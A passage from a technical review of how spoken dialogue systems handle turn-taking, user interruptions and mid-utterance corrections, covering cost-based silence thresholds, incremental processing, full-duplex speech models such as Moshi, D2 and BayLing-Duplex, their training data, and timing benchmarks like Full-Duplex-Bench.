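Trailing silence matters most for mid-utterance corrections. Suppose a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert", pauses for 640 milliseconds and adds "no, 40". A system that waits for 500 milliseconds of silence will start acting on the wrong amount. One that waits for 700 milliseconds, a common setting according to *DIUM* (Buß and Schlangen, 2011), will catch the correction, but it will also wait that long after every "yes". Raising the setting from 500 to 900 milliseconds would add eight seconds of silence to a call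 in which the user takes twenty turns.

### Choosing by comparing costs

The waiting time can vary. *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) assigns a penalty to each kind of timing error and has the system choose whichever action has the lower expected penalty at that moment.

| Error | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| False interruption | The system stops its prompt although the user isn't claiming the floor. | Fixed |
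| Overlap | The system keeps talking while the user claims the floor. | Can grow with time |
| Cut-in | The system starts talking before the user has finished. | Fixed |
| Gap | The system stays silent after the user has finished. | Grows with time |

When the user falls silent, the system has to weigh a cut-in against a gap. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has finished, judged from what was said before the pause. Long pauses in the middle of a turn are rarer than short ones, so the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the user has finished. If pauses within a turn last $\mu$ milliseconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, then after $\tau$ milliseconds of silence the probability becomes

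$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\tau/\mu}}$$

The system starts to speak once waiting costs more than speaking:

$$P \times C_G \times \tau > (1-P) \times C_U$$

Here $C_G$ is the penalty for each millisecond of gap and $C_U$ is the penalty for a cut-in. In their live test, Raux and Eskenazi set these to 1 and 5,000, so one cut-in counts as much as five seconds of silence. With an assumed average pause of 500 milliseconds, the system would wait about 300 milliseconds if $p$ is 0.9, 870 if it is 0.5, and 1,350 if it is 0.2. It would answer "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" quickly, but give someone who had stopped at "Transfer 50 euros to" more than a second to find the name.

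The cost model worked well on a public bus information line. In tests on recorded calls, a fixed threshold of 555 milliseconds cut callers off about 6.3 per cent of the time. The model matched that rate with an average delay of 320 milliseconds. Over ten days of live calls, 171 with the model and 148 without, it reduced the average delay by 193 milliseconds, with no significant change in cut-ins. The most useful clue was whether the words recognised so far resembled a complete answer. Zhao, Black and Eskenazi's *An Incremental Turn-Taking Model with Active System Barge-in for Spoken Dialog Systems* describes a later system that learned its policy by trial and error and wrongly cut callers off 37.1 per cent less often.

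With this method, as a system gets better at recognising complete requests, it leaves users less time to correct them. "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" is a complete request, so the model would wait only briefly after it, even though the user might still add "no, 40".

The same reasoning applies to barge-in, though Raux and Eskenazi tested it only on the ends of turns. If $q$ is the probability that the user is claiming the floor, the system should stop once $q$ times the cost of the overlap exceeds $1-q$ times the cost of a false stop. Suppose a false stop has a cost of 500 and overlap has a cost of 1 per millisecond. The system would then stop after 56 milliseconds of overlap at $q = 0.9$, and after 500 at $q = 0.5$. During a prompt about a payment, the cost of overlap could reasonably be ten times as high, so the system would stop after 50 milliseconds at $q = 0.5$, an adjustment that a single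 threshold for the whole call can't make.

### Partial input that can be withdrawn

The systems described so far mostly act on finished utterances. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) sets out how a system can start work while the user is still talking. Early results may be wrong, however. In the paper's example, a recogniser outputs "four", then changes it to "forty" after receiving more sound. By then, other parts of the system may already be using "four".

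They divide everything the system works with into small units, such as a word or a destination. Each unit records which earlier units it was built from, the confidence its producer assigned to it, and whether it is final. A component can add, revoke, or commit a unit (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025, *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*). Committing a unit guarantees that the component will never revoke it. When a component revokes a unit, the components further along must also revoke whatever they built on it.

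A travel assistant could process "to New York, no, Boston" like this:

| Heard so far | Words | Destination | Flight search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | Add "to" | None | None |
| "to New" | Add "New" | None | None |
| "to New York" | Add "York" | Add New York | Add a search for New York |
| "to New York, no" | Add "no" | Lower the confidence in New York | Hold the search |
| "to New York, no, Boston" | Add "Boston" | Revoke New York, add Boston | Revoke the old search, add one for Boston |
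| Silence | Commit the words | Commit Boston | Commit the search for Boston |

The words "New York" stay in the first column because the user did say them, and the system removes only the destination built on them. With "four" and "forty", the word itself was a mistake, so the system revokes it. Schlangen and Skantze designed the mechanism mainly for the second kind of change and left self-corrections for later work, but it suits both.

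A system can commit late and still respond quickly. In Schlangen and Skantze's number-dictation system, the recogniser committed its words only after two seconds of silence, but the other components used them as soon as they arrived. Because the system also analysed intonation, it could respond with a backchannel in about 200 milliseconds, whereas systems that relied on silence alone typically needed at least 750 milliseconds.

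Revised input becomes a problem when the system has already acted on it in a way the user could notice. Buß and Schlangen describe a case where a travel system recognises "from Hamburg" and highlights Hamburg on a screen, but the recogniser then withdraws the word "Hamburg". They consider three responses. The system could wait for its results to settle, but avoiding most revisions takes a wait of roughly 800 milliseconds, longer than the usual silence threshold. It could undo the highlight and keep no record of it, but then it would not understand if the user mentioned the highlight. They prefer that the system register the conflict, remove the highlight and say "sorry about that".

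Large language models don't fit this scheme neatly because, as Kennington and colleagues point out, they only extend their input and have no operation for withdrawing part of it. A developer can get around this by running the model again on the whole utterance each time a word arrives. The run on "to New York, no, Boston" may well produce the right city, but it doesn't cancel the search that an earlier run started for New York, so other software has to compare the two results and revoke what has changed. Kennington and colleagues found plenty of work on making recognisers and speech generators incremental, but very little on the component that decides what to do.

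### Finding corrections in a transcript

Before a system can revoke "New York", it has to recognise that "no, Boston" is a correction and work out what it replaces. Such repairs are common in ordinary speech. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, a thesis on modelling spoken dialogue, found that 10.1 per cent of the words in its recordings were either in the replaced part of a repair or in its editing term. Many repairs also overlapped, with a second correction changing words from the first.

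Early programs usually cleaned up the sentence before analysing it. *Processing Self Corrections in a speech to speech system* (2000), on speech translation, treated the replaced words as if they were a translation of the replacement. In "on Monday, no, on Tuesday", this method can pair "on" with "on" and "Monday" with "Tuesday" to find where the mistake began. There are fewer words to pair when someone abandons a sentence and starts a different one.

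An assistant that reacts word by word needs to detect corrections before the sentence ends. *Strongly Incremental Repair Detection* (2014) describes a program that checks for them as each word arrives, using simple measures of fluency and similarity. In "likes, uh, loves", the second verb is an odd continuation of the first but closely resembles it, and both facts suggest a replacement. The program then lowers the system's commitment to "likes" without erasing it. Keeping the corrected words helps with requests such as "Send the invoice to Anna, no, send it to Mark", where "it" refers to "the invoice" in the part the user corrected.

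Even a perfect detector would need some of the replacement before it could identify a repair. In an experiment described in the thesis, people listened to repairs through a filter that left little more than the intonation. They noticed a repair only after the next word had begun, though in about two-thirds of cases before they could recognise that word.

Language models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that, across languages, current models still did worse at answering questions and translating when transcripts contained natural disfluencies. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested models that take in speech directly. Most could handle mild disfluency, but their performance fell sharply as it became severe. Both results cover disfluency in general, including plain repetition, so they don't show how often models misinterpret a speaker's correction.

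### Cleaning up after a barge-in

When the user interrupts a reply, the system has to clean up its own output as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE2*, describe a recent research assistant, TASTE2 VoiceBot, that still uses a separate detector. The detector examines sound in chunks of 100 milliseconds. If silence changes to voice during playback, it signals a barge-in before the recogniser has finished a word. A coordinating program then takes four steps:

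1. It closes the connection to the speech generator, which halts synthesis.
2. It discards all the audio that hasn't been played.
3. It resets the interruption signal so that the next barge-in will register.
4. It opens a new connection for the next reply.

The stored conversation also has to match what the user heard. OpenAI's tools let developers cut the stored reply back after an interruption. With VoiceBot, the user's device requests each piece of audio when it is ready to play it, and VoiceBot adds the matching words to the history only after delivery, so words in discarded audio are never added.

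Suppose a system stops the audio when the user interrupts but keeps the unspoken words in its history. The assistant has generated "Transferring 50 euros to Robert, from your savings, with a fee of 2 euros." The user cuts in after "Robert" with "No, 40." Because the full sentence is in the history, the language model treats the account and the fee as already known to the user. It replies, "Okay, 40 euros. Shall I send it?" The user says yes and pays a fee that the assistant never mentioned aloud. Anyone who later checked the transcript would see the fee stated before the user agreed.

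Ström and Seneff had noticed the problem in 2000. If a caller interrupts a list of Chinese cities after "Beijing, Guangzhou, Harbin", they are very unlikely to say "Shanghai", because the system hasn't offered it yet. But a caller who has heard "Northern Europe, Southern Europe, Eastern Europe" may well say "Western Europe", because the rest of the list is obvious. Ström and Seneff concluded that the record should include what the caller heard and an estimate of what the caller could infer. Such an estimate makes sense for interpreting a choice from a list, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that someone knows about a fee.

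Telephone developers could also track how much of a prompt a caller had heard by placing markers in it. In an example from Nuance's manual, an advertisement counts as heard if the caller interrupts at least five seconds into it.

VoiceBot's record of what the user heard is less exact than the precise match Chen and colleagues describe. Its speech generator produces 0.6 seconds of audio for every five text tokens (words or parts of words), and the record grows by whole pieces of audio. If the user interrupts partway through a piece that has already reached the device, the record may include a few words the user didn't hear, such as an amount.

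### What a separate detector cannot do, and why it survives

In VoiceBot, an "mm-hm" triggers the same clean-up as "No, 40". The program discards the rest of its reply before the recogniser has identified the sound. The assistant could generate the rest again, or resume with an "um" as Ström and Seneff's system did, but it can't avoid the false stop. VoiceBot also never starts speaking while the user is talking, so it can't give backchannels of its own.

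VoiceBot makes better use of language when deciding whether the user has finished. After only 100 milliseconds of silence, the language model estimates whether the words so far form a complete turn. If not, the assistant keeps waiting. In a standard test, the better of two versions of the model wrongly took the turn in 14.6 per cent of artificial pauses, but in 38.9 per cent of pauses from real conversations. VoiceBot was also slow to reply. In a small comparison in March 2026, it began replying an average of 2.7 seconds after the user finished, while ChatGPT Voice took 1.4 seconds and Gemini Live took 4.0. Most of VoiceBot's delay came from generating speech, so a faster detector would hardly have shortened it.

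A cascaded system also loses the user's tone of voice. To preserve the tone, TASTE2 attaches a description of the sound to each piece of text.

Separate components still appeal to developers. A company can replace its recogniser or language model without retraining everything else, and can adjust the detector for a noisy call centre by changing a few numbers. Training one model to handle both text and speech can also make it worse at language. Chen and colleagues report that on a set of spoken questions, Moshi, an early full-duplex model, kept 83 per cent of the accuracy of the text model it was built from, and a smaller model called Mini-Omni kept only 30 per cent. TASTE2 kept 98 per cent, though the figures come from different test conditions. For a business that mainly needs correct answers over the telephone, separate components may be the better choice, even if the assistant sometimes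 stops speaking when someone coughs.

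## Speech models that listen while they speak, 2022 to 2026

A separate detector has to judge an interruption without much help from the language model. Since 2022, researchers have been building models that process the user's voice while producing the assistant's, so the model itself predicts when to fall silent. Companies later adopted this approach. In April 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* presented Seeduplex, a full-duplex successor to the half-duplex speech model in the Chinese assistant Doubao. OpenAI's GPT-Live followed three months later.

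### Turning sound into tokens

Language models use tokens from a fixed list, so engineers convert sound into tokens with a codec, a program that cuts a recording into short frames and turns each one into a few whole numbers called audio tokens. The codec can also turn the numbers back into sound. The codec in Moshi, a speech model from 2024, uses 80-millisecond frames and represents each with eight numbers between 0 and 2,047. The first number gives a rough version of the sound, along with information about the words, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. One second of audio therefore becomes 100 numbers, whether it contains speech or silence, because the codec encodes whatever the microphone picks up.

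*Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model, dGSLM, could learn turn-taking from audio alone. It learned from 2,000 hours of telephone calls, with each caller on a separate channel and no transcripts. Its two linked networks, one per speaker, generate both sides of a conversation at once, including laughter. Its turn-taking sounded more natural than a cascaded system's.

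dGSLM didn't run live, so nobody could talk to it. It also had no text model to draw on, and *Investigating the Effects of Large-Scale Pseudo-Stereo Data and Different Speech Foundation Model* (2024) reports that dGSLM's conversations tended not to make sense. This was an early sign that a model can learn the timing of conversation without learning much about its content.

### Moshi and the prediction of silence

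*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full-duplex speech model that could hold a conversation in real time. Kyutai, a French research lab, built the model on top of a text model with 7 billion parameters. It handles three parallel streams: the user's voice, its own voice, and an "inner monologue", which is the text of what it is saying.

The model takes one step every 80 milliseconds. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that a large network reads the latest tokens from all three streams and predicts the next text token. A smaller network then uses the result to predict the eight audio tokens of Moshi's voice. Predicting the text first made the speech more fluent and accurate, probably because most of the model's knowledge comes from written text.

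People say only a few words per second, so most of the 12.5 text tokens in each second don't represent words. According to *TurnGuide* (2025), Moshi's training places each word's token at the moment the speaker says the word and fills the remaining positions with padding, using a special padding token just before the next word.

A cascaded assistant is silent when its speech synthesiser is idle, but Moshi produces output continuously. To stay quiet, it predicts padding for the text and the sound of a quiet room for the audio, and to start talking it predicts a word. It does not divide the conversation into turns, so it needs no turn detector. Défossez and colleagues report a delay of 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice, roughly the gap between human speakers.

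Moshi reacts fast but is still not a good conversationalist. Kyutai's *Moshi*, a set of slides from a talk, reports that the model replies too quickly, stays silent or misses the point.

### A barge-in, frame by frame

Moshi has no single token that means "stop", so its decision to stop is spread across its predictions of text and sound. The decision is easier to see in the assistant described in *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, November 2026), which also works in frames of 80 milliseconds but explicitly marks the start and end of its turns. One network, the "thinker", writes one token per frame: part of a word, a pause, padding, or a signal that takes or yields the floor. A second network, the "talker", turns this text into sound three frames later.

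Suppose the assistant is saying "Transferring 50 euros to Robert, from your savings" and the user says "No, 40" just as it finishes saying "Robert". The timings below are invented, but their total is close to the average of 0.75 seconds this system took to stop in one test.

| Frame | Time since the user began | User says | Thinker writes | Loudspeaker plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–80 ms | Start of "no" | "from" | End of "Robert" |
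| 1–2 | 80–240 ms | "no" | Pause | End of "Robert" |
| 3 | 240–320 ms | End of "no" | "your" | "from" |
| 4–5 | 320–480 ms | Nothing | Pause | "from" |
| 6 | 480–560 ms | Start of "forty" | Yield | "your" |
| 7–8 | 560–720 ms | "forty" | Padding | "your" |
| 9 | 720–800 ms | End of "forty" | Padding | Silence |

The model decides to yield at frame 6, almost half a second after the user began speaking. The assistant still says "your" because the talker runs three frames behind, which adds 240 milliseconds to the stop latency. The thinker could have yielded at frames 0, 1, 3 or 4, but it produced a different token each time. It had no choice at frames 2 and 5 because a pause, once begun, lasts a fixed number of frames. After yielding, it keeps listening to the user, and when the user finishes it can speak again and say "Okay, 40 euros."

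The model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same audio can lead it to stop at different frames on different runs. If a model had a 0.1 per cent chance of yielding at each frame while nobody was interrupting, it would have a 12 per cent chance of breaking off during a ten-second answer of 125 frames. If it had a 20 per cent chance of yielding at each frame after the user cut in, it would still be talking five frames later in about a third of cases.

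Chen and colleagues apply a small set of fixed rules before each draw to limit the damage from a bad one. While the assistant is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor. During its turn, it can say the next piece of a word, pause or yield. Without these rules, the model might draw a word in the middle of a silence and then have to continue from a sequence unlike anything in its training.

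Writing words only as they are about to be spoken also keeps unheard words, such as the fee in the earlier example, out of the history. Here the thinker never wrote "savings", so there is nothing to delete.

### The main designs

Moshi combines its parallel streams at every frame, so the conversation takes up one position per 80 milliseconds however many people are talking. *NTPP* (2025) points out that Moshi learns to predict its own side of the conversation given the user's, whereas dGSLM learns to predict both speakers.

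Other systems alternate short stretches of the user's speech and the assistant's in a single sequence. *FLM-Audio* (2025) calls this time-division multiplexing. *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) uses blocks of 0.8 seconds, each with 10 tokens of the user's speech, 5 of text and 10 of the assistant's speech. This format is attractive because an ordinary language model can process it without changes to its architecture. *OmniFlatten* likewise adapts a text model in stages without changing its architecture. However, the sequence gets longer, and much of it records the user's silence.

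Blocks also delay the reaction to a barge-in. If the user says "no" 100 milliseconds into a 0.8-second block, BayLing-Duplex receives the word 700 milliseconds later, when the block is complete. Fang and colleagues chose this length because shorter blocks left too little room for text and made the timing erratic.

Another approach has the model generate control tokens that switch it between listening and speaking. *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Models* (2024) did this with a text model, which received the user's speech only as text from a speech recogniser and replied through a synthesiser. *SALMONN-omni* (2024) connected the language model directly to a network that processed the user's speech continuously. The model produced one token to start speaking and another when it had finished its answer or the user had interrupted.

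SALMONN-omni also leaves audio tokens out of the language model's vocabulary. It passes sound in and out as lists of continuous values, which may better preserve the model's knowledge of text. In tests where it had to decide for itself when to answer, the later version described in *SALMONN-omni* (2025) was on average 35.9 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than earlier open full-duplex models. To improve its timing, that version added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out behaviours and training strengthens those that score well.

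These approaches can overlap. BayLing-Duplex uses a single sequence, but it also has tokens for staying silent and for starting and finishing a reply, and it began as a half-duplex model.

### Converting a half-duplex model

Training a full-duplex model from scratch takes a lot of speech. Chen and colleagues note that Moshi's training included 7 million hours of audio. They instead adapted Qwen3-Omni, an existing model that understands speech but talks in turns, by keeping its 30 billion parameters fixed and training 97 million new ones. Converting the Thinker, the part of the model that generates text, took about 30 hours on one processor. They add that this figure excludes Qwen3-Omni's earlier training, which had already used a great deal of audio.

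Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, give the clearest account of why conversion is possible. Both kinds of model, they argue, do the same calculation:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} p(Y_i \mid X_i, H_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the latest piece of the user's speech, $Y_i$ is the model's output and $H_i$ is everything that came before. Each piece is a whole turn in a half-duplex model. A full-duplex model keeps the same turn-by-turn structure but makes each turn a fixed-length chunk, which may be as short as 80 milliseconds, and its output for most chunks may be silence.

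The conversion has two stages. Speech models usually interpret each moment of sound partly from the audio that follows, which a live system doesn't have yet. D2 therefore first trains a copy of the part that processes sound to match the original's results using only the audio received so far. It then trains the whole model on dialogues cut into chunks. During a conversation, the model receives the user's latest chunk and its own speech from the previous chunk, and generates the next chunk.

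D2 writes one text token per frame until its reply is complete, which is much faster than it speaks. When the user interrupts, the text may therefore already contain the end of a sentence that D2 hasn't spoken, as in the earlier case of the unheard fee. D2 also receives its own voice one chunk late, which gives it some evidence of what it said.

### How the user's voice should enter the model

When the user talks over the assistant, the model has to continue its own sentence while processing the user's. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (May 2026). They built two versions of a full-duplex assistant on the same small text model (1.7 billion parameters) and gave both the same training.

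The first version fuses the streams. At every step it adds together the numbers that represent the user's speech, the assistant's text and the assistant's speech:

$$y = u + m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{audio}} + g(c) \odot f(c)$$

The last term is a learned adjustment based on all three streams, $c$, in which $g$ controls how much of the correction $f$ to apply. The main model receives only the blend $y$. The second version keeps the user's speech outside the main sequence as a separate memory, which the model accesses through extra cross-attention layers.

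| After the user interrupts | Fusion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses what the user said | 72% | 32% |
| Carries on with the old answer | 17% | 41% |
| Average stop latency | 0.74 s | 1.18 s |

The fusion version performed much better overall than the cross-attention version, which had about half a billion more parameters. Fusion answered spoken questions more accurately and resumed properly after 96 per cent of backchannels, against 86 per cent with cross-attention.

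The cross-attention model had one advantage over the fused model, which was that when it failed to stop, it usually finished its original sentence coherently. The fused model often produced nonsense that seemed to mix the user's words into its own sentence. In the transfer example, a fused model might say "from your savings, 40, arriving no Friday", while the cross-attention model would say "from your savings, arriving Friday." The garbled version leaves the user unsure which amount will be sent, whereas the fluent one at least makes it obvious that the assistant missed the correction.

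The evidence for that advantage comes from listening to examples of failures, without counting how often each kind occurred. The main figures come from a single small model, and a larger one might keep the two voices apart better. On this evidence, though, it makes little sense to give up so many successful interruptions for tidier failures.

### Making interruptions for training

Recordings of real conversations with each speaker on a separate channel are scarce. The 2024 work on pseudo-stereo data produced 15,600 hours by splitting ordinary single-channel recordings into two channels. Most recent systems rely on artificial conversations. A language model writes or rewrites a dialogue, a speech synthesiser reads both parts, and a program places them on separate tracks. To create an interruption, the program starts the user's next turn early so that it overlaps the assistant's answer, then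 cuts the answer off a little later.

| System | How the program creates an interruption | How long the assistant keeps talking |
|---|---|---|
| BayLing-Duplex | The user's next turn starts at a random point in the answer. | 0.8 to 2 s |
| D2 | Half of the user's later turns start during the answer. | The signal to stop comes after 0.64 s. |
| Fusion and cross-attention models | The user asks a follow-up about a phrase just spoken, or a question from another dialogue. | 0.32 to 0.96 s, usually 0.32 |
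| Chen and colleagues' thinker | The next question starts 35 to 70 per cent of the way through the answer. | 0.8 to 1.3 s |

The delays in the last column matter because a model learns to react at about the speed its training examples show. All of them exceed the usual target of about 200 milliseconds, but they give the model time to take in some of the interruption before it stops speaking. At 0.64 seconds, D2 would probably have received "no" and part of "forty".

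Varying the delay seems to help. Lu and colleagues' fused model addressed the user's words after 72 per cent of interruptions when the delay varied, 67 per cent when it was always 0.48 seconds, and 58 per cent when it was always 0.32 seconds. Removing the explicit tokens for interruptions affected speed even more, raising the average stop latency from 0.74 to 1.90 seconds.

Training also has to correct for how rare the decision to stop is. An assistant is silent for thousands of frames and yields only a few times, so it could make very few errors in training by always predicting no change. Developers therefore weight mistakes on rare tokens more heavily. D2 gives padding a weight of 0.05, ordinary words 1, and the tokens for responding and for being interrupted 20. Chang and colleagues tested a smaller model with all these weights set to 1. It answered 62.2 per cent of finished user turns,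 down from 100, and took its turn after 90.5 per cent of interruptions, down from 99.

Fang and colleagues used pairs of examples to train BayLing-Duplex to stop sooner when interrupted. Both examples in a pair had the same words, but in the worse one the assistant kept talking for 3 to 5 seconds after the interruption. Training the model to favor the better timing shortened the average overlap from 1.51 to 1.10 seconds.

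Later measurements of the same model are hard to reconcile with theirs. Fang and colleagues found that it began answering within 3 seconds of an ordinary question in 92 per cent of tests. Chang and colleagues, using the official software, measured an average of 5.57 seconds. They attribute the delay to the component that turns the user's speech into tokens, which can need up to 4 seconds of sound at a time. A user would notice that delay even if the language model made its decision quickly.

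### What artificial overlap leaves out

The interruptions in these four recipes are new questions or follow-ups, so a model trained on them learns to abandon its answer and start another. That suits "Wait, what's my balance?" far better than "No, 40". These examples don't train the model to change one amount and keep Robert, the account and the date, as "No, 40" requires.

The artificial user also doesn't compete for a turn to speak as real speakers do. Its synthesised question continues at the same pace whatever the assistant does, and never turns into a correction such as "No... no, I said 40." The timing is artificial too, because these programs place the interruption at random or within a broad range, not where a sentence could end.

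Training on clean audio causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained with perfect silence between the user's words. Its score on 13 spoken questions fell from 4.31 out of 5 to 1.10 when they added faint room noise. The component that took in the user's voice produced a stronger signal for an empty room than for speech, and the fusion component added that signal to every word of the answer. Training on noisy recordings solved this only when they also allowed those components to change. The question set was tiny, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

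Training data may also lack echo. BayLing-Duplex's training data puts the user's voice on an otherwise silent track, without the assistant's voice leaking back from a loudspeaker. In practice, such a model depends on an echo canceller to remove that leakage.

Backchannels are also hard to imitate. Lu and colleagues chose them from a list of typical words and added them to finished conversations. Chen and colleagues had only 701 dialogues for teaching the assistant to give its own backchannels, which they repeated eight times. They say it is unclear how well the behaviour carries over to other conversations.

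### The price of listening less often

D2 can process the user's speech in chunks of different lengths, which makes it possible to measure the drawbacks of slower listening. The table gives results for the version based on Qwen3-Omni. VoiceBench tests general ability with spoken requests and is scored out of 100.

| | 80 ms chunks | 160 ms chunks | 320 ms chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before answering an ordinary turn | 0.521 s | 0.539 s | 0.710 s |
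| Delay before answering an interruption | 0.403 s | 0.432 s | 0.571 s |
| Short pauses it waits through | 21.3% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| VoiceBench score | 70.1 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Computing time per chunk | 56.9 ms | 110 ms | 216 ms |

Going from 80 to 160 milliseconds barely slows the response, and going to 320 adds less than 0.2 seconds. The VoiceBench scores show no clear trend, and the test used only 200 questions from each of its parts, so the differences may mean little. At 1,040 milliseconds the model scored 73.0, but it took 1.30 seconds to answer an interruption. These delays measure when the new answer begins, so they are not stop latencies.

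Converting the model to full duplex lowered its score more than any choice of chunk length did. The original half-duplex Qwen3-Omni scored 86.8 on the same test. On the part about following precise instructions, the score fell from 80.7 to 37.2 with 80-millisecond chunks. That drop is worrying for an assistant that has to keep track of an amount, a recipient and a date.

The pause results are the most discouraging for mid-utterance corrections. With 80-millisecond chunks, D2 started talking in nearly four out of five short pauses in the middle of a user's turn. A user who hesitated before adding "no, 40" would often hear the assistant start on the wrong amount. Longer chunks helped only from 640 milliseconds, where D2 waited through 55.1 per cent of pauses. Chunk length can't be the whole explanation, because a version based on another model, LLaMA-Omni 2, waited through 74.5 per cent with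 100-millisecond chunks. D2 was trained to respond 640 milliseconds after the user's last sound, which may have given it something close to the fixed silence threshold of an old telephone system.

Frequent listening also uses a lot of computing power. With 80-millisecond chunks, D2 kept a powerful graphics processor busy 71 per cent of the time to serve one conversation. The model has to keep processing during silences, or it would miss the next interruption.

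Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, tries to reduce this cost without listening less often. The method starts from a model that is already full-duplex and has it predict up to 16 frames ahead, for both the user and the assistant. The assistant plays the part of the prediction it is most confident in, one frame at a time, while a quick check compares the user's actual speech with what the model expected. If they differ too much, the system throws away everything it hasn't yet played and runs the full model again. It makes the change when

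$$-\log q(x) + \log P(\text{alternatives}) - \log P(y) \geq -0.5$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability the model gave to the sound that actually arrived, and $P(y)$ is the probability of the text token it had planned. Suppose it was 95 per cent sure of its next token, with 5 per cent for the alternatives. If the user stays silent as expected, and the model had given that silence a probability of 0.6, the left side is about −2.4 and the plan stands. If the user says "no", a sound it had given a probability of 0.01, the left side is about 1.7 and the system discards the plan.

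A version that looks ahead only during the assistant's silences ran 1.46 times as fast as the original, and listeners rated its speech as equally natural. A version that also planned its speech ahead ran 1.59 times as fast, but its naturalness rating fell from 3.93 to 3.54 out of 5. Without the check, the first version's response time to an interruption rose from 0.329 to 0.744 seconds.

Kim also tried skipping some of the model's steps and playing silence in between. One variant more than doubled the speed, but the delay before answering rose from 0.124 to 0.423 seconds, and the model gave less than a third as many backchannels.

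### A learned decision or a separate detector

The case for a learned decision is that the meaning of a sound depends on the conversation. Fang and colleagues argue that a detector with no access to the dialogue limits how well an assistant can interact, however good its language model is. *SALMONN-Omni*, the conference version of the 2025 work, adds that errors build up as separate modules pass results to one another. Lu and colleagues' fused model supports the case for a learned decision, since it usually kept speaking after backchannels and still addressed most interruptions, which a detector that judges only by duration can't do.

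The fused model took far longer to stop, however, than sipgate's telephone detector, which reacts to any voice almost at once. A detector with fixed settings is also more predictable, because it always makes the same decision about the same sound, while a model that draws its tokens at random may not. When the detector makes a mistake, a developer can change a threshold in seconds and test the result, whereas Fang and colleagues needed a new set of paired examples and 200 further training steps to make BayLing-Duplex stop sooner.

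The detector is also cheaper for a company with many callers, since a small program can monitor the microphone while the large model is idle. Developers can also give the detector more information without building it into the language model. *SoulX-Duplug* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in module that predicts the state of the conversation as the user speaks.

The two approaches have come closest in how easily their decisions can be inspected. If Moshi talks over a user, there is no record of a decision to keep talking, only a series of predicted sounds. The thinker's yield token records exactly when the model yielded, and the fixed rules show which other moves were open to it. The rules change token scores before a token is sampled, so a developer could in principle also raise the score for yielding while the assistant reads back a payment, much like lowering a detector's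 threshold. The record still doesn't show why the model waited until frame 6. A simple detector's log does show why it triggered when it did, even if the only reason is that the sound had been loud enough for long enough.

For casual conversation, relying on the model's learned decision about when to stop seems worth an occasional missed interruption, because constant false stops would ruin the conversation. A bank has more reason to run a separate detector beside the model, so that a loud "stop" silences the assistant even when the model would have kept talking.

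## Tests of timing since 2025: does the assistant stop, and only when it should?

Since 2025, several groups have built automatic tests that play the same recordings to every full-duplex model and check how it reacts at a chosen moment. Before that, researchers compared these models by asking people to rate conversations, which is slow and hard to repeat, or by checking whether a model's pauses and overlaps were about as long as those in human recordings. The second method compared only averages, so a model could score well and still talk over a user who said "No, 40".

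### The takeover rate

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, introduced a measure that companies still quote when they launch voice models. A model "takes over" if it says anything more than a backchannel, which they define as speech that lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words. The takeover rate is the share of recordings in which this happens:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{TO}_i$$

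$\text{TO}_i$ is 1 if the model takes over in recording $i$, and 0 if it stays silent or only gives a backchannel. Whether a high takeover rate is good depends on what the user is doing. The test included dGSLM and Moshi from the previous section, Freeze-Omni (an open system with a separate module for turn-taking), and Google's Gemini Live.

| What the user does | Recordings | Desired rate | dGSLM | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | Gemini Live |
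|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in the middle of a turn | 216 | Low | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Talks at length, leaving openings for "mm-hm" | 55 | Low | 69.1% | 100% | 63.6% | 9.1% |
| Finishes a turn | 119 | High | 97.5% | 94.1% | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| Interrupts | 200 | High | 91.7% | 100% | 86.7% | 89.1% |

The other rows show that Moshi took over nearly every time, whatever the user did, so its perfect result in the last row isn't evidence of good timing. Its replies to interruptions also had little to do with what the user had said. A language model rated them 0.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38 for Gemini Live.

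This kind of result is possible because the definition of a takeover requires only speech. Taken literally, an assistant that ignored "No, 40" and went on reading out the transfer would pass. The test's timing is also loose, because the interruption always starts seven seconds after the user's first request ends, and a model that gives short answers may have finished speaking by then.

### Four kinds of overlap

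The same group's next test, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, plays new speech while the assistant is talking. It has 200 interruptions by the user, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks the user makes to another person, and 100 clips of background speech in a different, fainter voice. A language model then classifies a transcript of what the assistant said next by whether the assistant addressed the new speech, resumed its earlier answer, asked for clarification, or did none of these.

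The test also measures stop latency and response latency, which runs from the end of the user's speech to the assistant's next words.

| | Freeze-Omni | Moshi | Gemini Live | Nova Sonic (Amazon) | GPT-4o Realtime (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses an interruption | 72% | 50% | 33% | 24% | 78% |
| Resumes after a backchannel | 80% | 6% | 93% | 98% | 70% |
| Resumes after a remark to someone else | 25% | 19% | 99% | 90% | 2% |
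| Resumes after background speech | 25% | 7% | 30% | 98% | 4% |
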